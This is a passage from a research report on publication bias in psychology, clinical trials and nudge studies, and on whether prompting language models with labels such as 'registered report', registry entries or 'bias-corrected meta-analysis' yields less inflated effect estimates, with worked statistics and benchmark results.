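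Briggs and colleagues then estimated how many null results there should be. They assumed that average power in the discipline is 25% and that three-quarters of hypotheses are true. A test should then give a null result with probability 1 − 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.05, or 80%. If a typical study runs five independent tests, about a third of studies (0.8⁵) should find nothing significant. To match the abstracts they observed, a study that finds nothing significant can have only about a 4% chance of being published with a null result in its abstract. Across plausible assumptions, they estimate that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to enter the published record.

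| Political science abstracts | All statistical articles | Preregistered articles |
|---|---|---|
| At least one significant result | 94% | 93% |
| At least one null result | 18% | 39% |
| Only null results | 1.7% | 6.3% |
| Number of articles | 39,820 | 1,098 |

Preregistered articles reported null results much more often, but nearly all of them still had at least one significant result. Only 6.3% had nothing but null results, far below the third that the model predicts without any selection, although preregistered studies may have more power than the model assumes. Briggs and colleagues add that authors who preregister may differ from other authors in ways the data don't record, so the extra null results may not be due to preregistration itself.

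### The two labels in a prompt

If the label "registered report" works as intended, it should mainly change how often the model reports success. For a psychological hypothesis it knows little about, a perfect predictor would write a positive result in about 44% of continuations, compared with 96% for an ordinary article. Some of this drop would correct for selective publication, and some would come from the replications and risky ideas among registered reports, but we can't tell from the rates alone how much comes from each. The estimate for a well-supported finding could therefore be too low, especially if the prompt doesn't name the finding.

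There is much less evidence on effect sizes. Among the studies that Schäfer and Schwarz could convert to correlations, the average was 0.18 for the 16 registered reports, 0.22 for the other 73 preregistered studies, and 0.40 for studies without preregistration. The difference between the first two averages could easily be chance. Sixteen studies are too few to say what effect size a model should give for a registered report, and they covered different questions from the ordinary articles.

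A prompt can imitate recognizable features of registered reports, such as the power analysis, which calculates how many participants a study needs. In O'Mahony's comparison, 43% of registered reports included one, against 13% of ordinary articles. But a power analysis usually states the effect the researchers expect, which they often take from earlier publications, so a user who imitates one may put an inflated number into the prompt. Giving the sample size without the expected effect avoids this.

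The label "preregistered" is weaker than "registered report" because preregistered studies differ less from ordinary articles. A model that had learned exactly what preregistered psychology studies report might still predict positive results about 68% of the time, as in the matched comparison, and could reasonably give an effect size close to the usual one. The label is also becoming more common, with nearly a third of statistical articles in the top three political science journals now preregistered. A prompt for a registered report should therefore mention in-principle acceptance, which ordinary preregistration doesn't involve.

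## Trial registries: antidepressants, side effects and forecasts of new trials

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) note in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* that major medical journals have been slow to adopt registered reports. If no journal published a drug trial's result, the most likely place to find it is the trial's entry in a public registry.

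### What a registry record contains

Researchers start a record on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest registry, by stating the trial's purpose, the patients they will recruit, the treatment each group (or arm) will receive, and the outcomes they will measure, such as the change in a depression score after eight weeks. Since 2008 the record has also had space for results. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results*, list its parts: the flow of participants through the trial, their characteristics at the start, the primary and secondary outcomes, and the adverse events. Nearly all of this is in tables, and there is no abstract or discussion in which authors could present a failed trial favourably.

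The fixed layout of a registry entry is easy to imitate in a prompt. A user can write the title, the arms with their numbers of patients and the primary outcome, then start the results table and let the model fill it in. The table usually gives an average and a measure of spread for each arm, so the user has to calculate the effect size. Suppose the model writes that depression scores fell by 10.4 points on the drug and 8.0 on placebo, with a standard deviation of 8. Then d is 2.4 / 8, or 0.30. A one-point error in the placebo figure would change d to 0.18 or 0.43, so a user should average many continuations. Averaging won't correct placebo figures that are wrong in the same direction every time.

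A prompt that begins a results table also conditions the prediction on the trial having posted results. Hu and colleagues report that 61,330 of the 292,133 interventional studies on the site (21%) had done so by March 2024.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

To find out what journals had left out about older antidepressants, researchers used records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company seeking approval for a drug must give the FDA the results of all its Phase II and III trials (the mid-sized and large trials in patients). The FDA receives the protocols beforehand, so a company can't hide a trial or switch its main outcome. The FDA's reviews of approved drugs are public, and Turner's group treats them as an unbiased record of the trials.

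An earlier paper of the same name (2008) compared these reviews with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 appeared in journals. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that conveyed a positive outcome, and only three appeared with results that matched the FDA's judgment. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive. The effect size calculated from the journal articles was 32% higher overall than the one from the FDA reviews, and between 11% and 69% higher for individual drugs.

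Using the same data, *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that every fluoxetine trial had published results, yet the drug's effect size was 10% lower in the FDA data than in the published articles. That difference must come from how the articles reported the trials, not from missing trials. The paper also plotted the published estimates against their precision, a common check for missing studies, and found no sign of any for the 12 drugs.

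Turner and colleagues later repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. All 15 trials that the FDA judged positive were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven were published as negative and six were not published. The last two, both of desvenlafaxine, were published only in a joint article that led with a significant result. That result came from pooling the trials and handling dropouts differently from the primary analysis. With the primary method, the pooled effect was 0.10 and not significant.

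| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials (drugs) | 74 (12) | 30 (4) |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials reported as negative | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size, FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

(The 11% is the update's own count, 4 of 37 trials, one more of each than in the 2008 paper.)

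Turner and colleagues credit the improvement largely to new rules on registration and reporting, and to a change in what the profession tolerates. Larger trials probably helped too, because selection inflates their results less. The median trial grew from about 148 patients to 440. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap for the newer drugs disappeared, and both sources gave 0.33. This is weak evidence of fair reporting, because the FDA chooses which doses to approve partly by how well they did in the same trials.

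A registry would have helped little with these drugs. In Turner and colleagues' list of the 30 newer trials, 22 have a registry identifier, and all 22 were published in a journal in some form. The other eight have none, and they include all six unpublished trials. A model that had memorised every registry record would therefore lack the same six trials as the journals. At best, the records could have corrected what it had learned about the two desvenlafaxine trials, which do have identifiers. Other texts may mention the missing trials, since one review article cited the FDA's file on five vilazodone trials and called them "astonishingly unfavorable".

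For older drugs, then, the opening of an FDA statistical review may be a better prompt than a registry record, if the model was trained on enough of these reviews. But the FDA reviews that Turner's group used come from approval packages, which leave out antidepressants that never reached the market, so an estimate based on them would be too high for an untested compound. Even a prompt that moved a model's estimate all the way from the journals' figure to the FDA's would lower it by only 0.10 for the older drugs and 0.05 for the newer ones.

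### Side effects

An adverse event is anything undesirable that happens to a patient during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused it. Serious ones include deaths and hospital admissions. Journals often print no numbers for harms, whereas the main problem with their numbers for benefits is that they are inflated.

*Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* examined 202 trials that had both a registry entry with results and a journal article. *Evaluation of consistency in adverse event reporting between trial registry and publications* (Strikić and Pranić, 2026) did the same for 68 trials of COVID-19 drugs.

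| Item reported | Trials | In the registry | In the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| All serious adverse events, by arm | 202 | 99% | 63% |
| Total number of adverse events | 202 | 96% | 63% |
| Withdrawals because of adverse events | 202 | 80% | 76% |
| Serious adverse events (COVID-19) | 68 | 99% | 84% |
| Deaths from any cause (COVID-19) | 68 | 100% | 79% |

In the COVID-19 trials, 14 articles did not report whether anyone had died. Some of these trials had no deaths, but readers couldn't tell that from the article. The registry described more kinds of serious event than the article in 33 trials and fewer in six.

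Other comparisons are less one-sided. *Consistency Between Clinical Trial Registry Entries and Journal Publications in Transfusion Medicine* found different totals of serious adverse events in 24 of 45 trials, with the higher total in the registry for 19 and in the article for five. *Benefits and harms of Risperidone and Paliperidone*, on two antipsychotic drugs, also had access to clinical study reports, the long documents that companies write for regulators. Across 35 studies it counted:

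| Source | All adverse events | Serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical study reports | 4,434 | 650 |
| Journal articles | 2,296 | 82 |
| Registry reports | 747 | 130 |

The registry had more serious events than the journals but only a third as many events overall. The total is probably lower partly because registry entries usually list less serious events only if they were common. In the 202-trial comparison, this was true of 174 of the 176 registry entries that did not list every event. A registry prompt is therefore reasonable for questions about deaths or hospital admissions but poor for questions about rare, mild side effects.

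Missing events tend to affect counts of side effects more than comparisons of risk. *Reporting of Adverse Events in Published and Unpublished Studies* (Golder, Loke and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 28 comparisons of this kind. Relying on published versions alone would have missed between 43% and 100% of the adverse events, with a median of 64%. But adding unpublished data to 20 meta-analyses of risk seldom changed the direction or significance of the result much, and mostly made the estimates more precise. The risperidone study likewise found no significant difference between the sources in relative risk (the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group).

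We would expect this pattern if articles leave out events from both arms in similar proportions. If 6% of patients on a drug and 3% on placebo have a serious event, and the articles mention only half of the events in each arm, the relative risk is still 2 but the extra risk falls from 3 percentage points to 1.5. A registry label should therefore change a model's estimate of the extra risk more than its estimate of the relative risk.

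### What registries still miss

The first gap is trials that never entered a registry, such as the six antidepressant trials. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but leading journals announced only in 2004 that they would require registration before a trial starts. Turner and colleagues note that many journals still publish trials that researchers registered late or never. Of the 68 COVID-19 trials, 27 began before they were registered.

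The second gap is missing results. US law requires sponsors of certain trials to post results within a year of the primary completion date. According to Citeline, a company that sells information on drug development, the rule covers interventional trials with a link to the United States that involve a product the FDA regulates, except Phase I trials and small feasibility studies of devices. Psychotherapy trials involve no such product, so the registry filter is weaker for the depression question at the start of this report than for antidepressants.

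Compliance is incomplete even among the trials the rule covers. On March 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about overdue results. Citeline reports that, by the agency's internal figure, 29.6% of applicable studies had no results submitted. *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), in the *National Law Review*, adds that the FDA counted trials "highly likely" to fall under the rule, so the figure is approximate. Citeline also reports that some messages seem to have reached sponsors who had a valid reason for delay or whose results were still in quality control.

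Enforcement has been light. By the time of Turner and colleagues' update, the law allowed fines totaling more than $5 billion, and the government had collected none. In October 2026 the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

Results also arrive late. *Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* followed 12,240 cancer trials for a median of 80 months. Only 10.6% had reported results anywhere within one year of completion, and 51.1% within five. By the end of follow-up, 22.9% had results only on ClinicalTrials.gov, 21.8% only in a journal and 15.9% in both, while 39.3% had reported none. The registry therefore adds many trials that journals lack, but a model trained on registry text alone would miss nearly as many that appear only in journals.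 Reporting is better for studies that the FDA requires or that companies promise at approval. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (2026) describes research in which the vast majority of completed studies of this kind had public results.

A missing result biases the average only if it differs from the results that sponsors post. A count of overdue trials can't show that companies were suppressing unfavourable results, as the FDA's commissioner said when announcing the messages. Suppose that posted results average d = 0.30 and that 29.6% of trials are missing. If the missing trials resemble the others, the true average is also 0.30. If the drugs in them had no effect, it is 0.704 × 0.30, or about 0.21. Nobody can tell from the registry alone where the true average falls in this range.

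The third gap is that the registered plan may not be the original one. Researchers can edit a record after registration, including its outcomes, and a web page normally shows the latest version. Strikić and Pranić used the version from before each article appeared so that later edits would not affect the comparison. A text predictor trained on a copy of the page learns from whichever version was current when the copy was made, so it may learn a revised outcome as if the researchers had planned it from the start. Late registration can cause a similar problem, because researchers who register after the trial begins may already have seen some data when they name their main outcome.

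### Forecasting new trials from registry results

Registry text helps to predict results. Hu and colleagues tested whether a trial's registration can be used to predict in which arm serious adverse events will be more common, using 22,107 two-arm trials from ClinicalTrials.gov. A pretrained language model turned each registration into a list of numbers, and a smaller network learned to predict the result from them. The best version reached an AUC of 77.6%, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen trial with more events in the experimental arm above one without, so guessing gives 50%. A simpler model given only structured facts, such as the trial's phase and funding, reached 69.3%. Doane's doctoral work, *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025), obtained 74% when predicting from registry text whether trials succeed.

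Both projects trained a predictor on registry data. *CT Open*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), comes closer to the proposed remedy because it places registry results in a language model's context. CT Open is a public forecasting contest that went online in April 2026. Each question concerns one outcome of one randomized drug trial. More than three-quarters are "superiority" questions, which ask whether the treatment did significantly better than the comparison. "Endpoint" questions ask whether the trial met a stated goal, and a small third group asks which of two arms, if either, did worse.

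Wang and colleagues first tested models on two sets of past trials. The Winter 2025 set has 605 questions on 314 trials with no public results before January 31, 2025, and the Summer 2025 set has 857 questions on 240 trials with none before August 31, 2025. In the basic condition, the model received the trial's description, the patients it would admit, the arms and the outcome. In the retrieval condition, it also received about 15 completed trials on average that resembled the new one in drug mechanism, design, outcome and patients, and their results from ClinicalTrials.gov. The prompt told the model to reason about the differences before answering.

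The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each possible answer, so guessing scores 50%. Where there are two numbers, the second is the score with retrieval.

| Model | Superiority, Winter | Superiority, Summer | Endpoint, Winter | Endpoint, Summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 63.8 | 61.6 | 71.5 | 66.5 |
| Small neural network | 57.9 | 67.6 | 72.3 | 67.8 |
| o3-mini | 68.3 → 69.2 | 71.9 → 72.9 | 70.2 → 73.5 | 59.5 → 59.0 |
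| GPT-5 | 71.2 → 71.9 | 73.7 → 73.8 | 77.6 → 78.0 | 58.2 → 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.9 → 69.6 | 73.7 → 74.1 | 80.2 → 81.9 | 57.9 → 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.2 → 62.3 | 59.4 → 61.0 | 53.7 → 66.3 | 53.6 → 58.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 58.0 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 61.8 | 54.2 → 64.2 | 52.3 → 57.8 |

On superiority questions, retrieval improved the three commercial models by a point or less. Its effect on endpoint questions ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 4.9. The two small open models gained more, perhaps because they started with less information about earlier trials.

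The first two rows are simple baselines trained on the text of 7,292 older trials and on features such as phase and enrolment. Both beat every language model on the Summer endpoint questions. On the Summer superiority questions, a logistic regression scored 73.1%, level with GPT-5. The language models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

In preliminary experiments, retrieving animal and observational studies consistently lowered the models' scores, and retrieval became more useful once Wang and colleagues restricted it to similar completed trials. This fits the idea that some sources mislead a model, but it is weak evidence about publication bias, because these studies can mislead for other reasons. Results in animals often fail to carry over to patients even when researchers report all of them, and in observational studies a drug's effect can be hard to separate from differences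 between the people who take it and those who don't.

Models also made wrong forecasts when they relied on similar trials without accounting for how those trials differed from the new one. To forecast a trial named MIRACLE, Qwen2.5-14B retrieved a comparable trial named MARVEL and relied on its result. But MIRACLE enrolled the patients that MARVEL had excluded, so the error resembles a composition effect.

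CT Open does not show whether the remedy gives less biased estimates. It scores forecasts of whether a result is significant, not of how large the effect is. It also never gave a model the journal versions of the same 15 trials, so we cannot tell whether registry results made the forecasts less optimistic than journal results would have.

### Recall and prediction

A model may appear to forecast a trial when it has already read the result. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026, *JMIR AI*) measured this on 250 cancer trials that leading journals published between 2005 and 2023. Of these trials, 58.4% met their main goal. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 labeled each trial positive or negative from varying amounts of text.

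With the title and abstract, the models were right 96% to 97% of the time. With the title alone, they were right 79% to 88% of the time. Few titles can have stated the outcome, because only 13 of the 250 needed changing when Windisch rewrote the papers to reverse their results. The models must have relied on hints, such as the type of drug, or on memory of the trial. With only the DOI, the code that identifies an article online, accuracy was 63% to 67%, slightly better than always answering "positive". Even then, the models may not have remembered the trials, since a DOI often reveals the journal and year.

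The reversed abstracts tested whether memorized results override the text. The models followed the altered result 96% to 99% of the time, and adding the original DOI lowered this by at most about a percentage point. An explicit result in the prompt therefore usually overrides a memorized one. A registry-style prompt with an empty results table gives the model no result to follow, so for a well-known trial it may fill in a number memorized from the journal article. Anyone testing such prompts on old trials could mistake good recall for good forecasting.

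To rule this out, Wang and colleagues ran automated searches for any public mention of each trial's results before the cut-off date, including in news stories, blogs and company accounts. They then checked 50 of the accepted trials by hand and found no earlier results for 49. For the other, they found only a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, and they dropped that trial.

Wang and colleagues also deliberately ran Claude Opus 4.5 on the Winter questions, although its training data extended to August 2025 and could have included the answers. It beat o3-mini and GPT-5 on most Winter measures and lost to them on most Summer ones, which they take as a sign that it was recalling Winter answers. Its endpoint accuracy fell from 80.2% in Winter to 57.9% in Summer. But GPT-5's fell almost as far, from 77.6% to 58.2%, so the Summer endpoint questions were probably harder, and recall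 can explain only part of Claude's drop.

The contest can score forecasts only for trials with reported results. Its initial pool typically holds more than 10,000 trials, and a first web search for results cuts it to about 2,000. Many of the rest have not finished, but if sponsors of failed trials report later or not at all, the benchmark will contain too many successes. A model that had learned from the journals to be too optimistic would then lose fewer points than it should.

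## Bias-corrected meta-analyses: the size of nudge effects

A registry helps only if somebody entered the trial and posted its results. Otherwise, researchers can still try to infer what is missing from the pattern of published studies. Bias-corrected meta-analyses do this, which makes them an attractive genre to prompt for, because the estimates they report already allow for selective publication. But in a recent dispute over nudges, the choice of statistical model moved the estimated effect from moderate to roughly zero.

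### What pooling does to bias

A meta-analysis collects the studies of a question, puts their results on a common scale such as Cohen's d, and averages them. If study i found an effect dᵢ with standard error SEᵢ, the usual pooled estimate is

$$\hat d = \frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2 + \tau^2},$$

where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. If all the studies measure the same effect, τ is zero, and a study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. If true effects vary, the τ² term evens out the weights and small studies gain influence. Those are also the studies that selection inflates most.

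Averaging removes chance errors because they fall on both sides of the truth, but selective publication pushes every estimate the same way. In the first section's example, a drug has a true effect of 0.20 and journals print only significant positive results. Pooling 20 of the published trials, with 50 patients per group, gives an estimate of about 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.59. Pooling 100 narrows the interval to between 0.46 and 0.54 but brings the estimate no closer to 0.20.

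Pooling studies also preserves their other faults. A reader of the blog Statistical Modeling (2022) pointed out that a large meta-analysis of nudges had included 11 articles by Brian Wansink, a food researcher who has had several papers retracted.

### Regressing effects on their standard errors

Small studies need larger estimates to reach significance, so if journals select for significant results, published effects will rise with the standard error. One correction is to fit a line to this relationship and extend it to a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study, whose estimate this selection could not inflate.

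The precision-effect test, or PET, fits the line

$$d_i = b_0 + b_1\,SE_i + \text{error},$$

weighting each study by 1/SEᵢ², and takes b₀ as the corrected effect. Its companion PEESE (precision-effect estimate with standard error) uses SEᵢ² in place of SEᵢ, which gives a curve that flattens out as studies get larger.

The table applies both to three invented trials. Each trial reports the average statistically significant result expected for a trial of its size, first for a drug with no effect and then for one with a true effect of 0.20.

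| Patients per group | Standard error | Published d if the true effect is 0 | Published d if the true effect is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| *Weighted average* | | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| *PET* | | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| *PEESE* | | 0.10 | 0.18 |

For the last column, the three weights are 400, 100 and 25. The weighted mean standard error is 0.067 and the weighted mean effect is 0.23. The best-fitting line has a slope of 1.90, so the estimated effect at a standard error of zero is 0.23 − 1.90 × 0.067, or 0.10.

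PET is correct when the drug does nothing, because the average published effect is then always 2.34 times the standard error, and a straight line through such points ends at zero. When the drug works, nearly all large trials pass the filter, so the published effects level off at 0.20 and the straight line ends below them. PEESE is more accurate in that case but estimates an effect of 0.10 for a drug that does nothing. Analysts therefore usually run PET first and switch to PEESE only if PET's estimate is significantly above zero. With few studies, that test often misses a small real effect, so analysts keep PET's estimate, which in this example is half the true effect.

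Both methods also treat every link between study size and effect size as bias. If a team delivers a treatment more carefully to 50 patients than to 800, the small trial's larger effect is real, but PET removes it anyway.

### Estimating the filter

A selection model describes the filter itself. In the simplest version, which the statistician Larry Hedges proposed in 1984, a single number ω gives the chance that a non-significant result is published relative to a significant one. van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, write the model in terms of z, the estimate divided by its standard error. If f(z) is the distribution of all results before filtering, the published results follow

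$$f(z \mid \text{published}) = \begin{cases} \omega f(z)/C & \text{if } |z| < 1.96 \\ f(z)/C & \text{if } |z| \ge 1.96, \end{cases}$$

where C = ω Pr(|z| < 1.96) + Pr(|z| ≥ 1.96) is the overall chance of publication. A computer searches for the f and ω that make the observed results most probable.

The search can work because the significant results give information about the missing ones. In trials with 50 patients per group, about 60% of the significant positive estimates lie between 0.392, the cut-off for significance, and 0.50 if the true effect is 0.20, but only about 29% do if the true effect is 0.50. A high proportion of significant estimates just above the cut-off therefore suggests a small effect. Once f is known, ω can be calculated by comparing the share of significant results expected under f with the share among the published studies. The same calculation gave one-thirtieth for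 ordinary psychology articles.

### From 0.43 to about zero

A nudge changes how a choice is presented but leaves people free to choose, for example by registering them as organ donors unless they opt out. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 450 effects from over 200 studies with about 2.1 million participants. The average effect was d = 0.45, which a correction later lowered to 0.43.

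Mertens and colleagues found publication bias. Egger's test, which estimates the same slope as PET, gave 2.28, close to the 2.34 that a strict filter produces when there is no effect. They then applied selection models, assuming the strength of the filter instead of estimating it. Moderate selection lowered the average effect to 0.31, and severe selection lowered it to 0.03, or 0.08 in the corrected data. They thought the plot of effects against standard errors only partly supported the severe case. In the abstract, they report an average effect of 0.45 and a "moderate publication bias".

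Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied in the same journal that the bias was severe. They used robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA), which averages the estimates from selection models and PET-PEESE, giving more weight to the models that predict the data better. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections.

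| Analysis | Method | Average d |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | No correction | 0.43 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Moderate selection, assumed | 0.31 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Severe selection, assumed | 0.08 |
| Maier and colleagues | RoBMA, all results | 0.04 |
| Maier and colleagues | RoBMA, most precise result of each study | 0.11 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Andrews and Kasy's selection model | −0.01 |
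| Szaszi and colleagues | Average of adequately powered studies only | 0.07 |
| Szaszi and colleagues | Trim and fill, which adds mirror images of studies that seem to be missing | 0.08 |

The title of Maier and colleagues' letter is stronger than some of their results. They found that the full data were about equally probable with and without an average effect, while the most precise results were about three times as probable with one. After correction, the estimated effect of nudges that only supply information fell from 0.25 to 0.00. The estimate for nudges that change the structure of the choice, such as defaults, fell from 0.58 to 0.12 or 0.23, and the evidence on them was inconclusive. Effects also varied between studies in every area except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average is close to zero. Szaszi and colleagues also stress this variation and name defaults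 as one of the few exceptions to their doubts.

### Trials that nobody filtered

A correction is easier to trust if it agrees with studies that never went through the journals. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, assembled 126 such randomized trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest US "nudge units", teams that test nudges in government programmes. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up, such as the share of people who enrol in a programme, by 8.7 percentage points on average. In the nudge units' trials, they raised it by 1.4 points.

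DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by the low power of the academic trials, explains about 70% of the gap. Differences between the nudges explain most of the rest. Removing the 70% would lower the academic figure to about 3.6 points, still more than twice the nudge units' figure. Even a prompt that perfectly corrected for selection would therefore give too high an estimate for a government planning its own programme, because the academic trials tested partly different nudges.

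A few striking results also raise the academic average. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, showed that dropping a single paper lowers it from 8.7 to 6.4 percentage points. In that paper, a nudge appeared to triple the organic share of bananas sold, from 25% to 76%, but the study compared those sales with the previous week's rather than with a randomly assigned control group.

These results can be converted roughly to Cohen's d, the scale used in the meta-analysis. The nudge units' 1.4 points were an 8.0% increase, which implies that about 17.5% of people took up the offer without a nudge. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome at that level is about 0.38, so d is about 0.04. The same calculation for the academic trials gives about 0.20. The nudge units' figure matches RoBMA's 0.04, but this may be a coincidence, because only 7% of the studies that DellaVigna and Linos analysed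 met the inclusion criteria of Mertens and colleagues, which excluded trials that combined several techniques, among others.

*A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) pooled a broader set of 269 meta-analyses, covering nudges, incentives and similar measures in health, finance and sustainability. Adjusting for publication bias again reduced the average effect, though by less, from 0.173 to 0.063.

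### The choice of model

Corrected estimates from the nudge data range from −0.01 to 0.31. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argues in Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) that the near-zero averages come from an assumption about true effects, not from the data. Both RoBMA and the Andrews and Kasy model assume that true effects follow a normal curve, which is symmetric, but 91% of the observed effects are positive. A normal curve centred near zero has about as many negative effects as positive ones, so the models imply that researchers found many harmful nudges and never published them. The same data would arise if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones, and hardly any backfired.

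Schimmack's method, which drops the normal curve and uses only positive results, gives an average of 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This is an estimate of something narrower, since leaving out the negative results guarantees a higher average. Schimmack also points out that the step-function model (a selection model like the one above) puts the average of the positive true effects at 0.44, about the same as the original estimate. However, with the spread of 0.5 that this model estimates, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero has a mean of about 0.40, so the figure would be nearly as high even if the average nudge did nothing. His objection to the symmetry assumption still stands, so the true average could be well above 0.04, but the published studies alone aren't enough to tell by how much.

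RoBMA averages over models, which keeps an analyst from picking the one that gives the answer they want. Averaging doesn't correct a wrong assumption that all the models share, and here they all assume symmetry. Data Colada questions whether an average over such different studies is informative at all.

Large databases can help because a meta-analysis of 20 studies contains little information about the filter. Van Zwet and colleagues built one called Benchmarks of Empirical Accuracy in Research (BEAR) to study the quality and replicability of empirical research. They adjusted for publication bias by fitting the selection model above to 16 collections with about 180,000 studies, though comparing that bias across fields was not their goal. In the eight curated collections, mostly gathered for meta-analyses, non-significant results were at least 0.64 times as likely to appear as significant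 ones. In the six samples meant to represent whole fields, this ratio ranged from 0.08 to 0.56 and was highest for clinical trial registries. Meta-analysts who search widely seem to recover many results that journal readers would miss.

van Zwet and colleagues warn against reading too much into these figures. A study often reports several outcomes, and nobody knows which one decided its publication. The lowest value, 0.08, comes from a collection of confidence intervals, and authors may have reported non-significant results without giving an interval. They also note that with so much data, sampling error is negligible compared with uncertainty about the model, which more studies can't reduce.

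Replications allow a more direct test of corrections. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020), in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, matched published meta-analyses with preregistered, multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. The meta-analyses gave much larger effects on average, and the bias corrections that Kvarven and colleagues tried did not close the gap. Part of the gap may arise because a replication project tests one version of an experiment and a meta-analysis pools many.

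BEAR does somewhat better for whole groups of studies. After correction, the original psychology studies that the Open Science Collaboration chose to replicate had an estimated 30% chance of reaching significance, compared with 36% for the replications. For a second project covering the social and behavioural sciences, the figures were 48% and 51%. Significance rates depend on sample size as well as effect size, so these figures do not show that the corrected effect sizes were right.

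Researchers can also choose the correction after seeing what it does. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found that 27% of the 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021 had a preregistered plan. They checked 100 of these against their plans. Only 37 plans described how the researchers would assess publication bias. All 100 articles departed from their plans, typically in nine places, eight of which they did not mention. The study did not measure whether the departures changed any conclusions. But in the nudge data, the corrected estimate is 0.31 assuming moderate selection and 0.08 assuming severe selection, so a team that waits to choose the assumption can choose between those estimates.

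### Language models and expert reviews

A user who prompts for a bias-corrected meta-analysis wants the model to judge evidence as a careful reviewer would. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do this when given the studies. A systematic review searches for all the studies of a question and assesses their quality, and it often includes a meta-analysis. Polzak and colleagues turned the findings of 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international organization known for its strict methods, into 284 questions. For each question, the models received the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind the finding. They had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same under one treatment compared with another, or answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

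DeepSeek V3, the best of 25 models, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Three clinicians averaged 72% on 20 questions each, taking about ten minutes per question. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

Models in the benchmark rarely chose "uncertain effect", and they were less accurate when the evidence was of lower quality. One question compared the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in patients who started HIV treatment early and those who started late. Of the two studies, one found no significant difference and the other found a higher risk with early treatment. The model answered "higher", but the Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few events, the confidence intervals were wide, and the assessors knew which treatment each patient had received. Polzak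 and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked scepticism toward low-quality findings.

In a second example, a model failed to pool the results of three trials. The trials compared two ways for bystanders to give CPR, and none found a significant difference in survival, so the model answered that there was no difference. Pooled, the trials showed 21% better survival with continuous chest compressions, with a confidence interval from 1% to 46%. Each trial was too small to show this alone, and the model had only compared their separate conclusions instead of calculating the average.

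Polzak and colleagues also tried a second prompt, close to a genre label, that cast the model as a Cochrane review author and told it to grade each study's evidence before answering. Models still did worse on weak evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%. In another test, five models answered without seeing the studies and scored between 12% and 43%. A model asked to write a meta-analysis without being given any studies is in the same position.

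### "Meta-analysis" and "bias-corrected meta-analysis"

For nudges, a text predictor continuing "a meta-analysis of" should write an effect size near 0.43 or 0.45, the figures in the abstract that later articles repeat. Naming RoBMA in the prompt, or saying that the analysis adjusted for publication bias, should produce a figure near 0.04. Most meta-analyses lead with an uncorrected average, so the plain label "meta-analysis" should do little to remove the effect of selective publication from the prediction. The label may also make the inflated figure look more authoritative.

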